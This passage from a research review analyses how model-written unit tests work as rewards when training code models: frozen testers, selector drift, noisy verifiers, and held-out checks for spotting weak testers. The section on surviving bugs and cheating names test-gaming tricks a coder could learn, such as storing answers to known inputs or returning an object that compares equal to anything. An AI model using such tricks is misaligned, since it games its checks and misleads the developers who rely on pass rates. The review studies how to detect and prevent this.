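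Each tester also needed reference answers during its own training, even if the new coder did not. Reusing a tester would save work on tasks without reference answers, but CURE and *Code-A1* probably used tasks on which the tester had already trained, and ATGen's new coder trained on the same kind of competition problem as its tester. A stricter experiment would train a coder from another model family, at least as strong as the tester, on unfamiliar tasks with uncorrected tests. It would also include runs with ground-truth tests and with tests from the tester before its training, and repeat each run to measure how much the results vary.

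## When the coder improves and the tester stays fixed

CURE's run with a borrowed tester lasted only 150 steps, and by the end the coder was probably still much weaker at programming than the tester. In a longer run, the coder's programs keep changing while a frozen tester (one with fixed weights) keeps writing the same kinds of tests. The tester can lose its value as a reward even if its tests are as accurate as before.

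*Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) gives an example of a bug that could cause this. The task is to maintain two lists while following instructions to change an entry, find a minimum, or copy one list onto the other. A faulty program handles "copy" by making both names refer to the same list, so changing one later also changes the other. The program passes all 16 generated tests but fails four of the eight ground-truth tests. To expose the bug, a test must copy a list, change one of the two, and then check the other. The generated tests used short instruction sequences that never combined these steps.

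### How a fixed tester stops being informative

Suppose a coder writes 100 programs. Thirty are correct, 10 have a hidden bug like the one above, and 60 have obvious bugs. The tests are all correct but catch only the obvious bugs, and a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test. Training makes the rewarded programs more common. If it increases the correct programs and those with the hidden bug in proportion, the batch changes like this:

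| | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 30 | 60 | 75 |
| Programs with the hidden bug | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Programs with obvious bugs | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Programs that pass every test | 40 | 80 | 100 |
| Share of wrong programs that pass | 14% | 50% | 100% |

Training against the fixed tester raises the coder's share of correct programs from 30% to 75%. But it removes only the wrong programs that the tests can catch, so the share of wrong programs that pass rises to 100%. By then every program earns the same reward, and subtracting the batch average leaves no training signal. The hidden bug, which the tests miss, is now two and a half times as common as it was at the start.

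The outcome can also be worse than a standstill if the tester shares the mistake behind the hidden bug. Even when it doesn't, the correct programs and those with the hidden bug may not grow at the same rate. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO mathematically and finds that among several correct approaches to a problem, the one most common at the start eventually crowds out the others. A bug that the tests never catch earns the same reward as a correct approach, so by the same logic it could take over if it began as the most common approach that passes.

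Their analysis centres on a quantity J, the chance that a correct program earns the reward minus the chance that a wrong one does. If the reward comes from a single generated test, J is the same as the margin. A correct program passes with probability p_u and a wrong one with probability p_u × p01 + (1 − p_u)p00, and the difference between them is μ. In the simplest version of the model, the share of wrong programs, p, changes at the rate

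dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong programs die out, and if it is negative, they take over. Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy on other tasks rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

Rad and colleagues conclude that, as long as J is positive, errors in the reward slow learning but don't change where it ends. This holds only if the error rates stay the same, and in the table above J falls from 0.86 to 0.50 and then to 0 as the obvious bugs disappear. They note that the rates may drift, in which case the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. A positive J at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee that a frozen tester will stay useful.

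### Surviving bugs and cheating

The coder in this example wrote the hidden bug before training began, and the reward merely failed to discourage it. Cheating on the tests is a different problem, in which the coder learns to defeat the check itself. A program might store the answers to known test inputs, for instance, or return an object that Python treats as equal to anything. (The second trick wouldn't work against CURE's tests, which compare printed text.)

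Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what happens when tests wrongly accept programs that are not cheating. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, with five runs for each of two rewards. One reward used MBPP's own tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 extra tests per task from MBPP+. Zhang counted a program as wrongly accepted if it passed MBPP's tests but failed the extra ones.

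Wrongly accepted programs made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The earlier table would predict a flat share, since a quarter of the programs that pass have the hidden bug at every stage. If the coder were learning to cheat, the share should grow. Untrained models also produced most of the same wrong outputs, and a search of the wrongly accepted programs found no sign of cheating. Two other small models showed no growth over 800 steps, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

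The weaker tests did little measurable harm. On 292 tasks outside the training set, the coder trained on them scored 0.20 points lower than the other coder, and the 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. But training had improved the coders by only two to three points on MBPP and less than two on HumanEval+, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the benefit. It is also unclear how many of the programs counted as wrongly accepted were really wrong. Zhang checked all 2,821 and confirmed errors in 48%, but many of the others had failed because the extra tests were faulty.

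### Tests that reject correct programs

MBPP's tests err mostly by accepting incorrect programs, but generated tests also reject correct ones. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied both errors together. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP's tests, and each time a task came up, they decided at random whether to reverse every result in its execution table, turning passes into failures and failures into passes.

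With no tables reversed, the coder scored 89.0% on 90 other problems, a score based mainly on the share of tests passed. The score stayed within one point of this with up to 20% of the tables reversed, fell by 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped much further from 40%. The 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured average. The tolerance makes sense because reversing a table turns each program's normalised score into its negative. With 20% of tables reversed, 80% of the updates push the right way and 20% the wrong way, which leaves 60% of the original signal on average.

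Errors that affect programs separately seem to do more harm. Plesner and colleagues got a final score of 88.4% without errors. With an error rate of 10%, the score was 88.3% when they reversed whole tables, 86.3% when they reversed all the results of individual programs, and 85.2% when they reversed single results. Reversing one test's results for every program, the closest match to a mistaken generated test, gave 88.1%. However, most of these settings had only one or two runs for each model, and the errors were new each time, whereas a frozen tester that misreads a task will probably misread it again whenever the task comes up.

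They also tried a more realistic source of error by having a language model predict the test results instead of running the programs. The coder's best score fell from 90.0% to 87.1% when a 30B model made the predictions, and to 70.4% with a 4B model. Each figure comes from one run, and the two models differ in both how often they are wrong and the kinds of mistakes they make.

These experiments don't isolate the harm done by rejecting correct programs. Plesner and colleagues tried unequal rates of wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, but caution that their design can't determine which error matters more. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) treats the two rates separately and corrects the reward for both, but it studies mathematics rather than code.

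The theory does predict a difference. According to Rad and colleagues, doubling the length of training eventually cuts the remaining share of wrong programs to a quarter if the tests never reject a correct program, but only to half if they sometimes do. When nearly all the programs are correct, mistaken rejections keep adding random variation to the scores, so the few wrong programs stand out less. Both predictions again assume constant error rates.

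### Training on an untrained tester's tests

*ZeroCoder* compares three ways of training a coder with model-written tests. In the first, the starting model wrote a fixed set of tests and then trained only as a coder. In the second, it wrote new tests during training but was still not trained to write them. The third trained both roles together without ground truth, using four rules for guessing which programs were correct. The table shows average code accuracy after 150 steps on APPS problems.

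| Starting model | Untrained | Coder only, fixed tests | Coder only, new tests | Both roles trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 18.0% | 17.1% | 16.6% | 18.8–20.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 29.6% | 30.3% | 33.5–34.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 34.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 35.1–39.8% |

All six coder-only runs ended with a lower average score than the untrained model, and all 12 joint runs ended with a higher one. The evidence that the fixed tests failed to help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. The average weights six results equally, and two of them cover only 60 APPS problems each. Those two account for nearly all of the 7B model's 3.6-point fall, which amounts to 13 fewer problems solved. On CodeForces, the same coder improved from 8.0% to 10.3%.

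The tests were poor from the start. A single test from the untrained 7B model caught only 6.2% of planted bugs on LiveCodeBench and 14.6% on MBPP. *ZeroCoder* suggests, plausibly, that the coder improved until these tests were too weak to guide it. In that case the coder should have improved at first, but the final scores don't show whether it did.

The joint runs also turned test results into rewards differently. The coder-only runs required a program to pass every test, so a single wrong test could make a correct program fail, and 31% of the untrained 7B model's tests on MBPP were wrong. The joint runs rewarded the programs that a selection rule chose. The comparison therefore changes both the tester's training and the reward rule, although *ZeroCoder* presents it as isolating the effect of the tester's training.

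Another experiment in the paper gives better evidence that test quality matters. In joint training, part of the tester's reward comes from catching small bugs that a program plants in a likely-correct solution. Removing that part lowered the 7B coder's accuracy from 42.2% to 35.3%, barely above the untrained model. The tester was still learning, but it was no longer rewarded for writing tests that expose bugs.

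These results are only indirect evidence about a good transferred tester, because the coder-only runs used tests from models that had never trained as testers. In *Code-A1*, fixed tests from a finished tester came within 0.2 points of live co-training. *ZeroCoder* doesn't report the more relevant experiment of freezing its own finished tester and training a new coder on its tests. The results are compatible with hidden bugs surviving generated tests, and the list-copying program contains a bug that clearly could. But neither *ZeroCoder* nor Nunez and Najafirad tracked particular bugs through training or reported a coder learning to cheat on generated tests.

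### Selector drift

Without ground truth, *ZeroCoder* needs a rule for picking the programs that are probably correct. The coder earns a reward for each program the rule picks, and the tester earns part of its reward when a picked program passes its test. Such rules include counting passed tests, CodeT's method of scoring groups of programs, and a method from *B⁴* that weighs different ways of dividing the programs and tests into right and wrong. Each rule depends on assumptions about how reliable the coder and tester are, and these assumptions can become false as the models learn.

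CodeT's rule scores a group of programs that pass the same tests by multiplying the number of programs by the number of tests they pass. In an invented batch of eight programs from early in training, three correct programs pass six tests each, two programs with a shared mistake pass seven each, and the other three fail almost every test. The correct group scores higher, with 3 × 6 = 18 against 2 × 7 = 14. Later, the coder writes four correct programs and four with the shared mistake. The coder has improved, but the wrong group now scores 28 against 24 and gets the reward.

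*ZeroCoder* calls this selector drift. At several points in training, the researchers used official tests to check the programs that each rule picked on 300 training problems. With fixed rules, the share of picked programs that were wrong fluctuated and sometimes rose.

The remedy adjusts the *B⁴* rule before every training step. The current model writes programs and tests for 10 labelled problems, and the system tries 80 combinations of the rule's two settings and keeps the one that most often picks a correct program. This takes 2% of each step's time. The 7B coder reached 42.2%, close to the 43.2% it reached when trained with ground truth throughout. Under fixed rules, with the same 10 problems added to the training data, it reached between 35.0% and 37.4%.

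Results from single runs like these vary a good deal. One fixed rule scored 39.8% without the labelled problems and 37.1% with them, and the extra labels are unlikely to have caused the drop. Still, the adjusted rule also beat every fixed rule for the other two models, by at least 1.4 points for one and 2.0 for the other.

A developer could apply the same idea to a frozen tester by adjusting only the rule that turns passes into rewards. This would keep the tester reusable but require 10 labelled problems. The adjusted rule still couldn't add information that the tests don't provide. If none of the tests exposes the list-copying bug, no rule can use them to tell the faulty program from a correct one.

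### Refreshing the tester

The easiest way to refresh the reward is to have the frozen tester write new tests during training. A later set may catch a bug that an earlier one missed by chance, and the coder has less opportunity to learn the answers to particular inputs. But if the tester never writes the kind of test that exposes a bug, more tests won't help. In the *ZeroCoder* experiments, new tests did better than fixed ones for two of the three models but never raised the coder above its starting score. The developer also has to run the tester throughout training instead of generating the tests once.

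Training the tester further on the new coder's programs can change what it tests for. After UTRL's second round of training, the tester caught a further 8% of the improved coder's programs, so the old tester had missed some incorrect programs.

This further training removes much of the benefit of reuse. The developer again needs ground-truth tests, reference solutions or a selection rule that may drift. With *ZeroCoder*'s method, a training step for the 7B model took 574 seconds, and 83% of that time was spent running the programs, including the copies with planted bugs. The new tester also becomes more specialized to one coder, so a team with several coders would need to maintain several testers or train one tester on programs from all of them. The team also couldn't directly compare pass rates from before and after a tester update.

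### Anchoring the tester to ground truth

Another way to keep the tester reliable is to tie its reward to trusted tests. Nunez and Najafirad do this in CoVer, which trains one model as both coder and tester. The model writes 16 programs and 32 tests for each task. The system discards invalid tests and those that repeat another test's input or pattern of passes and failures, keeping 16 different tests where possible.

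The coder's reward is y, the share of ground-truth tests that its program passes. The tester's reward measures how much a test's result reveals about y, using a quantity called mutual information:

I = Σ P(e, v) log[P(e, v) / (P(e)P(v))]

Here e is the result of the generated test (pass or fail), v is a possible value of y, and the probabilities are the proportions in the batch. The reward is I if programs with higher values of y tend to pass the test, and 0 otherwise.

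In one example, eight of the 16 programs were correct. CoVer gave 0.685 to a test that all the correct programs and one wrong program passed, and 0 to a test that every program passed. CURE's reward would rank these tests the same way, at +7 and 0. But CURE needs a correct program to compare the others with, so the two rewards differ when no program is completely correct. CoVer can then still reward a test that programs scoring 6/7 pass and programs scoring 2/7 fail.

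The reward never checks a test's expected output directly, so if the better programs all share a mistake, a test with the same mistake can earn a reward. Small batches could also distort the measure. If all 16 programs had different values of y, knowing y would be enough to predict any test's results exactly. The reward would then favour tests that split the batch evenly, as long as the better programs were somewhat more likely to pass. Nunez and Najafirad argue that the measure needs no correction for small samples, which seems optimistic.

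CoVer raised average first-try accuracy from 30.2% to 35.9% for the 7B model and from 35.8% to 42.9% for the 14B model. The 7B model reached 33.5% when trained only as a coder on the same ground-truth tests, so the tester's role accounts for 2.4 of the 5.8 points gained. The models also scored 1.4 and 0.8 points above CURE's models of the same sizes, but those leads are uncertain. A second run of the 7B model scored 0.6 points lower. The CURE scores also match those Wang and colleagues published, although the two papers used different numbers of CodeContests and CodeForces problems.

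On held-out problems, 86.8% of the programs that passed all 16 generated tests were correct. If a coder were trained against this tester alone, incorrect programs like the other 13% would still pass. Nunez and Najafirad warn that the tester may also give wrong results on programs unlike those it was trained on, and they don't report using it to train another coder.

CoVer needs at least one ground-truth test for every training task, which removes the main attraction of a reused tester, its ability to supply rewards for tasks without tests. Training the 7B model took 72 GPU-hours, compared with 46 for the coder alone. A developer who already has ground-truth tests for every task can either train the coder on them directly or use more compute to gain a few more points.

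Labelling only the tasks where the tester is weakest would take less work. In Zhang's experiment, 16 programs per task from the untrained model were enough to predict where the weak tests would reward incorrect programs. On the tasks flagged in advance, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were incorrect, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of the incorrect programs that were rewarded. But finding those tasks required stronger tests for all 250, so a developer without such tests would need people to inspect a sample of the accepted programs.

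### Keeping a trusted test set aside

A developer can leave the tester frozen and regularly check the coder on separate tasks that have thorough, trusted tests. If the reward keeps rising while accuracy on those tasks stays flat or falls, the tester is probably no longer useful. The reward alone can be misleading. In Zhang's experiment, the coder trained on weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward than the other coder but was no better on new tasks.

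This keeps most of the convenience of reuse, since the developer labels the tasks once and can use them for every coder. But it takes more than the 10 problems that were enough to adjust a selection rule. With one attempt per task and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 16 percentage points for 10 tasks and 3 for 300. Sampling several attempts per task and reusing the same tasks makes changes easier to detect. The trusted tests must also expose the bugs the tester misses, and even then the developer only learns from them when to stop or refresh the tester.

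A stronger model could also read the programs that pass. In an exploratory study, Zhang asked GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge programs from two of the small coders without running them. Given one correct program and one confirmed wrong program that had passed the weak tests, GPT-5.6 would rate the correct one higher about 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. This check requires running a strong model on every program, and it may become less accurate as coders improve. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged programs they had written themselves, the figures were only 62% and 64%, and having each judge the other's programs did not help.
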